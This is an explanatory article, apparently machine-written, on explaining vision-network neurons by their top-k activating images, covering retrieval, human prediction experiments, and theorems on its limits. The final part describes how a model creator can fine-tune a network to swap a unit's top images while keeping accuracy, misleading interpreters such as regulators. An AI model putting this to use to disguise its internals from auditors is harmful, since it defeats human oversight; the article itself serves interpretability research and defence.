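# Top-k images as explanations of neurons, and how they can be manipulated

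## What does it mean to explain a neuron by its top-k images?

Top-k images are the k images in a dataset that produce the highest output in one chosen component of an image-recognition network. Interpretability researchers use them to explain what that component does. If the top nine images all contain dog faces, the component probably detects dog faces. The method has been around since at least 2009 and requires little more than running the network and sorting the results. But the results depend on the network's weights, which the network's owner can change. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2024) showed that some extra training can replace a component's top images with unrelated ones while the network still classifies images about as accurately as before.

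### Layers, channels and activations

A vision network is a function that takes an image, as a grid of pixel values, and returns an answer. For a classifier, the answer is a list of probabilities, one for each class. The function is made of layers, each of which uses weights to compute new numbers from the previous layer's output. Training adjusts the weights until the final answers are mostly right.

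In a convolutional network, most layers slide small filters across their input. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, describe a layer that applies a set of learned filters and sets every negative result to zero (ReLU). It then optionally keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood and evens out the scale across filters. The first layer of their network has 96 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels. Applying one filter at every position produces a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs and low elsewhere. This grid is called a channel or activation map. *Summit* (2019), which presents a visualization system for these networks, gives the example of an edge detector, whose channel has larger values wherever the picture contains an edge. The last few layers are usually fully connected, which means each neuron takes input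 from the whole previous layer and outputs a single number with no position attached.

A unit is either a channel in a convolutional layer or a single neuron in a fully connected one. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) report in *Don't trust your eyes* that the literature uses the word both ways. People also loosely call both "neurons", although a channel is a whole grid of neurons that share the same weights. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) treats a channel as one object because the shared weights measure the same feature at every position, which makes it reasonable to assume that the channel encodes one concept. The activation of a unit is the number it outputs for a given image. A channel outputs a map of numbers, so researchers have to reduce the map to a single number.

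Much of the work on top-k images uses photographs from ImageNet and a network called AlexNet. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, and most papers use the 2012 version, which has 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. AlexNet is the convolutional network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered in that year's ImageNet benchmark, where it had an error rate of 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up. It is tiny by current standards, with five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and about 60 million weights. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) uses a near-copy of AlexNet whose fifth convolutional layer has 256 channels, each a map of 13 by 13 numbers.

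Training rewards only the right final class and doesn't specify what any of those 256 channels should detect, yet some units match concepts that people have words for. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) describes units that match the concept "tree" in networks trained on natural scenes, though nobody had taught those networks the concept. Yosinski and colleagues found that channel 151 of the fifth layer responds to human and animal faces. ImageNet has no face class, but many of its photographs contain faces, which are useful partial evidence for other classes. If units like these are common, a person could hope to understand a network's internals unit by unit, given some way to find out what each one responds to.

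### The retrieval procedure

Top-k retrieval is the most direct way to find out. It goes like this:

1. Take a trained network, keep its weights fixed, and pick a unit and a probe dataset (the set of images to search).
2. Run every probe image through the network and record the unit's output.
3. If the unit is a channel, reduce its map to one number per image.
4. Sort the images by that number, highest first.
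5. Show the first k.
6. Look at them and name what they have in common.

One pass through the network gives the outputs of all its units, so explaining a whole layer takes hardly more computation than explaining one channel. For the 256 channels above and the full ImageNet training set, step 3 produces a table of about 330 million numbers. With k = 9, an observer sees only the top 0.0007% of the images for each channel, which is one reason to wonder how much those images reveal about the channel.

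Researchers choose different probe datasets. Zeiler and Fergus searched the ImageNet validation set, which the network had not trained on, whereas Yosinski and colleagues searched the training set. Nanfack and colleagues also used the training set, then checked whether the same changes appeared with validation images. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, describes using nine images as common practice, but no theory supports that value of k. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues had already criticized the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009) for leaving open how many images to keep for each unit and how to combine them.

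Step 6 is often harder than it looks. Zeiler and Fergus give a case from the fifth layer of their network where the top nine image patches seem to have little in common. They used a deconvnet, which runs the network's operations in reverse to highlight the part of an image responsible for an activation. It showed that the channel was responding to grass in the background of all nine patches, while people naturally look at the objects in front. Cropping can also help, by removing parts of the image that don't affect the activation. A position in a channel depends on only part of the image, its receptive field. The 2022 paper on concept relevance shows a set of top images whose common element is hard to spot at full size. Cropping each image to the receptive field of the most active position makes the relevant part easier to see, and a heatmap over the crop then highlights patches of orange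 and red. So the name a person gives a unit may depend on how much of each image they see.

### Turning a map into one number

The choice made in step 3 can change the outcome even when the network stays the same. Three ways of reducing a map are the maximum (its largest value), the mean of its values, and the squared norm (the sum of the squares of its values). An invented example with five probe images and two channels, each with a map of only four positions, shows how much the results can differ.

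| Image | Channel A map | Squared norm | Maximum | Channel B map | Squared norm | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brick wall | 4, 4, 4, 4 | **64** | 4 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bookshelf | 4, 3, 3, 3 | 43 | 4 | 2, 1, 2, 2 | 13 | 2 |
| Wristwatch on a table | 0, 5, 0, 0 | 25 | 5 | 0, 4, 4, 0 | **32** | 4 |
| Street lamp | 6, 0, 0, 0 | 36 | **6** | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 25 | **5** |
| Cloudy sky | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 3, 2, 2, 2 | 21 | 3 |

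With k = 2, ranking by squared norm gives the brick wall and the bookshelf for channel A, which an observer would probably describe as "rows of rectangles". Ranking by maximum gives the street lamp and the wristwatch, which the same observer would describe as "small round thing". The two sets don't overlap, though the channel and the images are the same. In channel B, both rules give the same top two images but in the opposite order, so with k = 1 the top image is the watch under the squared norm and the lamp under the maximum. Under the mean, the sky ranks first, with 2.25 against 2 for the watch.

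Suppose one image produces a weak response of strength s at all N positions in a map, and another produces a single strong response t and zero elsewhere. The maximum ranks the second image higher whenever t exceeds s. The squared norm gives totals of Ns² and t², so t must exceed s times the square root of N. Under the mean, t must exceed s times N. For a 13 by 13 map, N is 169, so the single response must be more than 13 times as strong as the weak one under the squared norm and more than 169 times as strong under the mean. The maximum therefore favours small, localized patterns, the mean favours textures and backgrounds that fill the frame, and the squared norm falls in between.

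Papers differ in how they reduce a channel's activation map to a single number. *Summit* takes the maximum, and Nanfack and colleagues take the squared norm. *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2020) lists the mean and the value at a single representative position, such as the centre of the map, as common choices. It argues that the mean works poorly for filters that produce both positive and negative values, such as an edge filter without a ReLU after it. The contributions of neighbouring pixels cancel in the average, which then measures little more than patches of colour and something at the border. It also objects that the value at the centre depends on the size of the receptive field, which makes different layers and networks hard to compare. The paper recommends taking the maximum within small regions and then averaging those maxima.

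Each of these rules measures something slightly different about the unit, and none is the correct one. Two sets of top images for the same channel are comparable only if the same rule produced them.

### One formula for photographs and synthetic images

In mathematical notation the whole search fits on one line:

x* ∈ argmax f(x), for x in X

Here f(x) is the unit's activation for image x, reduced to one number, and X is the set of images under consideration. "Argmax" means the input that gives the highest value, and ∈ ("is a member of") allows for ties. Top-k images extend this from the single highest-activating image to the k highest.

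Nanfack and colleagues use this formula to cover two methods. If X is a dataset, the computer can try every image in it, and the result is a real photograph. If X is the space of all possible images, there are too many to try. An input image for the network of Yosinski and colleagues has three colour values at each of 227 by 227 pixels, or 154,587 numbers that can all vary. The computer instead starts with an image of random noise, calculates for each pixel whether making it brighter or darker would raise the activation, changes all the pixels a little in that direction, and repeats. This is gradient ascent, and the resulting picture is a synthetic visualization. Training uses much the same calculation, but it adjusts the weights and keeps the images fixed.

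Unconstrained gradient ascent tends to produce images that activate the unit strongly but look like noise. Erhan and colleagues held the overall size of the pixel values fixed. Yosinski and colleagues added rules that make the image look more natural, such as shrinking extreme pixel values and blurring the image every few steps. They maximized f(x) − R(x), where R is a penalty for unnatural images. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) place all such methods on a spectrum by how strongly they constrain the image, from unconstrained optimization to dataset search, which permits only existing photographs.

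Synthetic images and dataset images have different strengths. The best possible synthetic image must activate a unit at least as strongly as the best photograph in the dataset, because every photograph is also a point in the space of all images. Geirhos and colleagues observe that in practice synthetic images usually activate units much more strongly than natural images do. Olah and colleagues argue that optimization separates what causes an activation from what merely tends to appear alongside the cause. Dataset search gives more variety, and it can also show images further down the ranking that activate the unit only moderately. Olah and colleagues used both methods on a unit of GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier. A simple synthetic image suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. Several more, optimized to differ from one another, suggested that it detected fur texture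 in general, and dataset images broadly confirmed this. One of the images that activated the unit showed a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur.

The function f depends on all the weights between the input and the unit, and the formula doesn't fix those weights. Fine-tuning means training a trained network further, usually for a new task or on new data. This changes f, so the same search over the same X can return different photographs. Nanfack and colleagues use fine-tuning to change top-k images. To measure how different the new images are without having someone look through hundreds of channels, they use CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained on pictures paired with text. CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and images with similar content get embeddings that point in similar directions.

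### Where the method came from

Studying a neuron by finding the inputs that activate it most is older than deep learning. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel recorded from cells in a cat's visual cortex while showing it different images, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at a particular position and angle. Searching for the images that most activate an artificial neuron follows the same method, but researchers can record from every neuron at once and show the network a million images.

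In 2009, Erhan and colleagues described retrieving high-activation images as the "simple way" to see what a unit does, but quickly set it aside in favor of gradient ascent. They raised the two objections about number and combination, and added that only some part of each image may be responsible for the activation, and it is hard to tell which part by looking. They used small networks trained on handwritten digits and patches of natural images 12 pixels wide. For most units, gradient ascent from nine random starting points produced roughly the same image, which surprised them.

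Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wrote the dataset version down formally and applied it to AlexNet with the ImageNet validation images. They treated a unit as one direction in the space of a layer's activations, which makes it possible to ask for the top images of any other direction too, including a random mixture of units. (The random mixtures gave sets of pictures that looked just as coherent, an awkward result for anyone who thinks single units are special.)

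In the same year, Zeiler and Fergus made top images something like a standard display. For each channel they showed the nine strongest activations instead of only the strongest, so readers could see what varied as well as what stayed the same. Across the layers of their network, the images went from corners and colour edges to textures, then dog faces and birds' legs, then whole objects such as keyboards in many poses. They also found gaps and artefacts in their pictures of AlexNet's first two layers, so they shrank the first filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and halved the spacing at which the network applied them, which improved classification.

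Yosinski and colleagues distinguished "dataset-centric" methods, which need images to search, from "network-centric" ones, which need only the network. Their software showed the top nine training images for a channel alongside nine synthetic images and the channel's live response to a webcam. Olah and colleagues also paired dataset images with synthetic ones, mostly to argue for the synthetic ones.

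### How researchers use top images now

Researchers still explain neurons by retrieving their top images, even though network designs have changed since the method was developed. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) describe retrieval as the simple strategy for estimating what a neuron prefers, but note that it can only find what the dataset contains. They generate synthetic images for three convolutional networks and for a vision transformer, a newer design that cuts an image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. Tools that automatically write a text label for a neuron also often start from its top images.

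Much of the recent use of top-k images involves sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. Researchers use them because they suspect that networks store more concepts than they have units, by spreading each concept over several units. The technique had become popular with language models, and *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) applies it to image encoders, models that handle images and text together, and image generators. Like units, the learned features arrive without names, and researchers name them from their top-k images. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) looks for features whose most activating images share as many labelled attributes as possible. For feature 3067, the shared attributes include a white throat and black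 eyes.

Researchers who use the method have also started to qualify it. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, write that people usually interpret these features in vision transformers by inspecting the patches where activation is highest. They object that a transformer mixes information from the whole image, so the patch where a feature is active may not be what activated it. One feature that seemed to detect open mouths also needed eyes and a nose, and they call it a "roaring face" feature. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) repeats advice from earlier work to supplement top-activating examples with controlled interventions, which means changing a feature's value and observing the effect on the model. A feature's top images can look coherent even when the feature has no effect on the model's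 output.

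## How much do top-k images reveal about a neuron nobody has tampered with?

If top-k images explain a unit, a person who has studied them should be able to predict how the unit responds to other images. Since 2020, a group based mainly in Tübingen has tested this with human participants. People predict well which of two images activates a unit more when one is among the unit's strongest activators and the other among its weakest. They do much worse when the activations are less extreme, or when they have to work out which part of an image matters.

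### Choosing between two images

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first of these experiments, on GoogLeNet, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. In each trial, one side of the screen showed nine images that activated a channel most strongly, the other side showed nine that activated it least, and two new photographs appeared in between. One of the new photographs activated the channel strongly and the other weakly, and the participant had to pick the one that activated it strongly. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The reference images were ImageNet photographs in some trials and synthetic visualizations made with the method of Olah and colleagues in others.

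The ten people in the first experiment picked correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% of the time with synthetic images. They were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without reference images, they scored close to 50%. The researchers had included the photographs only as a baseline and didn't expect them to work better. In a second experiment, 23 people picked correctly 91% of the time with photographs and 72% of the time with synthetic images. Participants who knew about convolutional networks did no better than those who didn't, and channels picked by hand for their clear visualizations were not significantly easier than random ones.

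But accuracy fell to 73% with only one strongly activating photograph and no weakly activating ones. This gives some support to the convention of showing nine, although the experiment didn't include any number between one and nine.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines a measure called explanation utility:

P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

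By this measure, photographs in the first experiment helped by about 42 percentage points, which is a lot. But the researchers made the task as easy as they could. They took the two new photographs from opposite ends of the channel's range to measure the best performance people could achieve, and they warned that the results might not hold for less extreme images. If a channel responds to dog faces, a participant only has to tell a picture full of dog face from one that has nothing to do with dogs. The experiment doesn't test whether participants can predict how the channel responds to a wolf, a dog seen from behind or a teddy bear.

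### Covering part of an image

A person can match pictures that look alike without knowing what the unit is responding to. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task that requires more than such matching. They took a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered in a flat colour. One copy had the square where it lowered the activation most, and the other had it where it lowered the activation least. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more strongly.

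The researchers recruited 323 people online and also took the test themselves. Without reference images, the online participants were right 60% of the time, since people can often guess that the important part of a picture is wherever there is something to see. They were right 67% of the time with synthetic images, and 66% to 67% with top photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, or photographs blurred outside the most important patch. The researchers' own scores were only 1 to 6 points higher, so carelessness among the online participants can't explain much of the result.

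Photographs therefore had an explanation utility of 6 or 7 points here, against 42 in the earlier task. That small gain looks less impressive next to simple rules that use no reference images. Always choosing the copy whose main object is least covered is right 63% of the time, and so is choosing the copy where the square hides an area with less contrast. A few units were easy, such as one that seemed to respond to a yellow and black pattern, but for most units people did only slightly better than chance.

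One reason is that features in photographs tend to occur together. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) gives the example of a unit that responds to feathers. Its top ImageNet images would probably be birds, and an observer couldn't tell whether the unit was responding to the feathers, the beak, the claws or the blue sky behind them. The answer "bird" is enough to predict that a parrot will activate the unit more than a lorry will, but it doesn't help much in predicting the response to a parrot whose wing is covered up.

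The occlusion test also has limits. Its squares had a fixed size and shape, so they often covered the relevant part only roughly, and all the units came from one network. It is still the more relevant of the two experiments for anyone using top images to find out *why* a unit activates.

### Larger networks and less extreme images

GoogLeNet dates from 2014 and has 6.8 million weights. Larger networks have more units to spread their concepts over, so their units might be easier to understand. In the 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the two-image task on nine networks, including a vision transformer, ConvNeXt-B with 89 million weights, and versions trained on 400 million images instead of ImageNet's million or so. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 randomly chosen units, and 76,000 of those responses passed the quality checks. Thirty people judged each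 unit.

People scored about 80% on all nine networks when the references were photographs, and they did better with photographs than with synthetic images on every network where the researchers tested both. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformers were slightly harder. Scale alone therefore didn't make units clearer in these networks. They all date from 2022 or earlier, so the study doesn't settle whether the same is true of the vision models of 2026.

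The researchers then made the task harder for two of the networks. They kept the same top images as references but chose less extreme new photographs. They took the strongly activating ones from the 99th percentile of the unit's range, then the 95th, then the 85th, and moved the weakly activating ones in from the other end in the same way. Performance dropped sharply at the 99th percentile, where it was already close to chance with synthetic images.

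The 99th percentile is not extreme in a dataset this large. Of the 1.3 million training photographs, about 13,000 activate the unit more strongly than an image at the 99th percentile does, and about 195,000 activate it more strongly than one at the 85th. The top nine are a tiny fraction of the images that activate the unit strongly, and people who have studied those nine have trouble even with images at the 99th percentile.

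This test would be unfair if the strongest images formed a separate cluster with its own meaning, because people could not then be expected to use them to predict weaker responses. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for such clusters by plotting the activations of 15 random units, and each plot showed a single hump that tapered off smoothly. They concluded that the harder images should belong to the same kind of behaviour as the easy ones. This is only partly convincing, because the 15 units came from GoogLeNet, while the harder test used two versions of ResNet-50. A single hump can also contain two kinds of image if both produce a similar range of activations. But if the top images did represent a different behaviour from the images just below them, that would be an even worse problem for explaining a unit by its top images.

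### Scoring units without people

The 2023 study cost about $12,000 in payments and covered only 767 units. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), replaced the participants with a program. It uses DreamSim, a model fitted to human judgements of how similar two images are, to compare each new photograph with the reference images. The probability that the program chooses correctly is

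p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

Here Δ₊ is the strongly activating photograph's average similarity to the top images minus its average similarity to the bottom images, and Δ₋ is the same difference for the weakly activating photograph. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and α is a constant fitted to a small part of the human data. The unit's machine interpretability score is the average of p over 20 trials.

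The scores correlate with human accuracy at 0.80 for individual units. The researchers estimate that even a perfect score could reach only about 0.82, because 30 answers per unit leave some noise in the measured accuracy. For averages over whole networks, the correlation is 0.98. The researchers also used the scores to predict accuracy on untested units. In each of two networks, they picked the 42 with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, then had 236 people take the test. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones.

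Because the scoring was automated, the researchers could score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. They found that networks with better classification accuracy tended to have units that were less interpretable, whereas the study of nine networks had found no such relationship for photographs.

However, the only information the program uses about a unit is which images rank highest and lowest. A high score therefore means that a unit's strongest images resemble one another and differ from its weakest ones. That is useful to know, and people evidently rely mostly on it in the two-image task too. But the score isn't evidence about the images in between, and a unit could score just as high if somebody had deliberately swapped its top images for an equally coherent set.

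Automatic scoring of this kind is also common in research on language models. *ScopeSAE* (2026), which studies features learned by sparse autoencoders, filters out features that activate too weakly or in too few contexts, then randomly picks 100 of the rest for each method it compares. GPT-4o receives the text passages that activate each feature most and returns a description and a score. The researchers checked GPT-4o's annotations against human ones, but as in the image experiments, the score is based on the strongest activations.

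### Units with several meanings

Some units, called polysemantic, respond strongly to several unrelated things. They are a problem for top-k images even when the observer is careful and the photographs are clear. For example, a channel might give activations of 8 to 10 for cat faces and 6 to 7 for the fronts of cars. If the probe dataset has a few thousand cat faces, the top nine images will all be cats, and so will the top hundred. An observer will call the channel a cat-face detector and miss its response to cars. Borowski and colleagues mention a similar criticism of synthetic images, which can miss a feature that produces only 70% of the maximum activation. Retrieval from a dataset has the same weakness if k is small.

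Top examples can look too simple, but they can also look like noise. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes a direction in a network's activations that combines ten concepts. If each of the ten strongest examples represents a different concept, an observer will see ten unrelated things and wrongly conclude that the direction has no meaning. In either case, the observer cannot tell from the top examples alone that they are misleading.

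It is hard to tell from the human experiments how common such units are. Zimmermann and colleagues note in the 2023 study that their approach assumes a network stores its features in individual units. Participants did better than chance, which suggests the assumption isn't completely wrong, but they would also do so if a unit had one dominant meaning and several weaker ones.

### The same neuron on different datasets

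The clearest demonstration that top examples depend on the probe dataset comes from text. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, represents a sentence in its final layer as a list of 768 numbers. Bolukbasi and colleagues treated each number as a neuron and looked for the sentences that activated it most, just as one looks for top-k images. They didn't change the model.

For neuron 221, the top sentences among about 164,000 questions from Quora asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. These results alone would suggest that the neuron responds to song titles. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top results were historical statements that began with a date. In a sample of sentences from novels, the top results were about characters taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Each list is coherent and suggests a simple explanation,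 but the three explanations are unrelated.

To find out how general this was, the researchers had two people look for patterns in many sets of ten sentences from four datasets, without knowing whether a set contained top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons but in only 14% of the random sets, so the patterns were mostly real. But they weren't the same from one dataset to the next, and each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average across the four. Random mixtures of neurons produced patterns as often as single neurons did, as Szegedy and colleagues had seen with images in AlexNet.

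How can one neuron have several consistent but unrelated patterns? Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons:

- Each dataset covers a narrow part of the possible sentences. A simple classifier could tell from BERT's numbers which dataset a sentence came from, so the highest point for a given neuron lies among very different sentences in each one.
- BERT puts similar sentences close together. If one sentence about songs happens to score highly for a neuron, its neighbours will too, and they are also about songs. The pattern then comes from the neighbourhood, whatever the neuron itself encodes.
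- People see patterns that may not be there. Some annotators found a pattern in little more than half of the sets they looked at, while others found one in almost all of them.

The second reason is a particular problem for top-k images, because the examples can be coherent even if the unit doesn't detect what they have in common. Image networks also give similar pictures similar activations, which is good reason to expect the same effect in them, but Bolukbasi and colleagues tested only text and left images to future work.

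They did find some meaning that was independent of the dataset. They sorted sentences by a neuron's activation, divided them into five groups, and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. It did for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in any one dataset, and for 1.9% in all four. That 1.9% is small but much larger than expected by chance, since a random order of five groups rises or falls steadily only 1.7% of the time in a single dataset.

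One response is to use a more varied probe dataset. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) searches the Pile, a large collection of smaller text datasets, and reports that the top examples for each neuron it studied came from at least two of them. It studies only neurons that promote one particular next word, because their behaviour is easier to identify. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum only in one kind of text. A varied dataset helps because examples of different meanings are ranked together, but examples of the strongest meaning can still take all the top places, as with the cats and cars above.

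ImageNet covers many kinds of object, but nearly all its images are ordinary photographs. Suppose a unit responds to radiators and, more strongly, to the ribs in a chest X-ray. Its top-k images will show radiators if they are drawn from ImageNet and ribs if they are drawn from a hospital's archive. If the hospital then uses the network on X-rays, the ImageNet explanation describes behaviour that rarely occurs there.

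### What the largest and smallest values leave open

The experiments measure what people can do with real units. Geirhos and colleagues approached the question mathematically after finding that ordinary networks process synthetic images quite differently from photographs. They asked what anyone could learn about a function from its largest and smallest values, even with perfect information and unlimited skill.

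As before, f(x) is a unit's activation for an image x. Pixel values and activations both run from 0 to 1. An ideal visualization gives the observer four things:

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

These are the images with the lowest and highest activations, and the two activations themselves. A "decoder" D is anything that uses these four things to predict f(x) for every other image x. It could be a person, a program or a formula. Understanding the unit, in this sense, means having a decoder whose predictions are right.

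There is one decoder that always works to some extent. It ignores both images and guesses the midpoint, (f_min + f_max)/2, for everything. Since f never leaves the range between f_min and f_max, this guess is never wrong by more than half the range:

‖f − D(Φ(f))‖∞ ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

The double bars with the infinity sign stand for the maximum error over all possible images. The midpoint guess is useless as an explanation because it gives the same answer for every image. Can a decoder that uses the top-k images guarantee a lower maximum error?

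It can't. The theorem is that for any decoder D and any function f in certain broad classes, there is another function f′ in the same class with exactly the same four values, Φ(f′) = Φ(f), for which

‖f′ − D(Φ(f′))‖∞ ≥ (f′_max − f′_min)/2

The observer can't distinguish f from f′, since what they have seen is the same for both. So whatever method they use, its largest error on some unit consistent with their evidence is at least as big as the largest error the midpoint guess could ever make. This holds for neural networks as well as for functions about which nothing is known.

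A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose an image is a single number x, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Units A and B both output 0 for black and 1 for white. Unit A's activation rises slowly to 0.02 at x = 0.9 and then steeply to 1. Unit B's rises steeply to 0.98 at x = 0.1 and then slowly to 1.

| x | Unit A | Unit B | Midpoint guess | Straight-line guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
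| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.011 | 0.989 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.998 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Unit A responds only to images that are almost white, and unit B to anything that isn't almost black, but their top and bottom images are the same. For the grey image at x = 0.5, any single prediction must be wrong by at least 0.489 for one of the two units, and flattening the slow parts of the curves brings this minimum arbitrarily close to 0.5. Always predicting the midpoint of the activation range gives an error of at most 0.5. A straight line from black to white is correct at both ends, but it is wrong by 0.88 for unit A at x = 0.9 and for unit B at x = 0.1.

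These units are ordinary. Both curves are increasing and piecewise linear, and a network with two ReLU neurons can compute either of them.

Geirhos and colleagues also considered an easier task, in which the observer only has to predict whether the activation is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. Their second theorem shows that this can't be guaranteed either, in most of the same classes. The table shows which kinds of prediction the four values make possible, depending on what the observer already knows about f.

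| What the observer already knows about f | Exact activation? | Activation within a small error? | Closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a black box) | No | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No | No |
| It is a neural network trained to minimize error on its training data | No | No | No |
| It can't change faster than a known rate L | No | No | Only if L is small |
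| It consists of flat pieces (piecewise affine) | No | No | No |
| It is monotonic | No | No | No |
| It is convex (bowl-shaped) | No | No | No |
| It is affine, with more than one input | No | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The most surprising row is the one for affine functions with more than one input, because an affine function is about the simplest kind, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. For an image with two pixels, compare 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ with 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂. Both functions reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black. If only the first pixel is white, the first function gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1. As in the feathers-and-beak problem, the best image shows that both pixels increase the activation, but not which one matters more.

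The theorem is about the extremes over all possible images, so it fits synthetic visualization better than retrieval. An inference from the definition of top-k, which isn't one of the paper's results, is that top-k images leave almost as much open. If a₁₀ is the activation of the tenth image, then every other image in the probe dataset has

f(x) ≤ a₁₀

and the ranking implies nothing more about it. With 1.3 million photographs, the other 1,299,990 could all have activations just below a₁₀, or all have zero, or be in any arrangement in between, and the top ten would be the same. Images outside the probe dataset don't even have this upper limit. Whatever else an observer concludes from the ten images comes from an assumption, usually that pictures which look alike get similar activations.

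### Worst cases and ordinary units

One objection is that the theorem concerns the worst case. It shows that a misleading f′ exists, but not how often training produces one. It also uses the largest error over every possible arrangement of pixels, nearly all of which are noise that nobody will ever show the network. A decoder that was right about every photograph but wrong about one patch of static would fail by this standard. People who use top images care about photographs and about units from ordinary training.

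The reply is a good one, and the human experiments support it. If real units behaved like a random choice among all the functions with the same extremes, Borowski and colleagues could not have measured 92% accuracy. Participants know a lot about what pictures of dogs or grass have in common, and that knowledge seems to be useful for the units that ordinary training produces. These results are compatible with the theorem because the experiments measure how well people do on typical units, while the theorem concerns what anyone can guarantee about an arbitrary one.

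But the experiments support the reply less than the 92% suggests. That figure comes from images at the two ends of the range, where top and bottom images should be most informative. The theorem is about the rest of the range, and accuracy fell sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues moved the photographs only slightly towards it. So the assumption that similar pictures get similar activations is useful near the top of the ranking but becomes unreliable quite soon below it. The assumption is also reasonable for a network trained only to classify images, but much less so for one also trained to have particular top images.

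## How can training replace the top-k images and leave the network's answers alone?

Fine-tuning can change a unit's top images without changing the network's answers because many patterns of activation lead to the same answer. If one unit's response to an image changes, other units or later weights can compensate.

### Who changes the model and who inspects it

Nanfack and colleagues imagine a model creator who wants to mislead an outside interpreter, who might be a regulator deciding whether to approve the model for release. The creator trains a network that performs well, fine-tunes it to change its top images, and then hands it over. The interpreter receives the altered weights, correctly retrieves each unit's top images from ordinary photographs, and names the unit by eye or with an automatic labeling tool. In the paper's illustration, a unit originally responds to round, rough-textured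 objects from several classes. After the manipulation, its top images are all goldfish, so an interpreter would probably call it a goldfish detector.

The creator has most of the advantages. They know the original top images, have the training data, and can change any weight. The interpreter has never seen the original network, so they can't compare the new one with it. Fine-tuning also keeps the architecture the same, so there is no added component to find. But the interpreter chooses the probe dataset, the value of k, and the rule for reducing a channel's map to one number. The creator has to guess these choices or hope that the change still works under different ones.

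The approach comes from work on saliency maps, which are heatmaps showing which parts of an image mattered most for a network's answer. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned three ImageNet networks so that the heatmaps highlighted the edges of the picture whatever it showed, while accuracy fell by about two percentage points. Their motivating example is a developer whose income-prediction model relies on race and sex, and who changes the heatmaps instead of removing the bias. They explain that two networks can classify the same images about equally well with differently shaped boundaries between the classes, and that heatmaps depend on those shapes. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe attacks that manipulate heatmaps through tiny changes to the image, without changing the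 model. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) reports that explanation maps for CLIP can also be manipulated while its predictions stay the same. Nanfack and colleagues applied the fine-tuning approach to units. A heatmap explains one answer, but top-k images explain one unit among many, and fine-tuning might simply have moved that unit's former role to another unit.

### The same outputs from different units

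Two hidden units and four images are enough to show how the top images can change without affecting the network's output. Suppose the network adds the activations of the two units to get its output, a score for "animal".

| Image | Unit 1 before | Unit 2 before | Output before | Unit 1 after | Unit 2 after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier | **5** | 0 | 5 | 1 | **4** | 5 |
| Spaniel | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
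| Goldfish | 1 | **3** | 4 | **3** | 1 | 4 |
| Carp | 0 | **3** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

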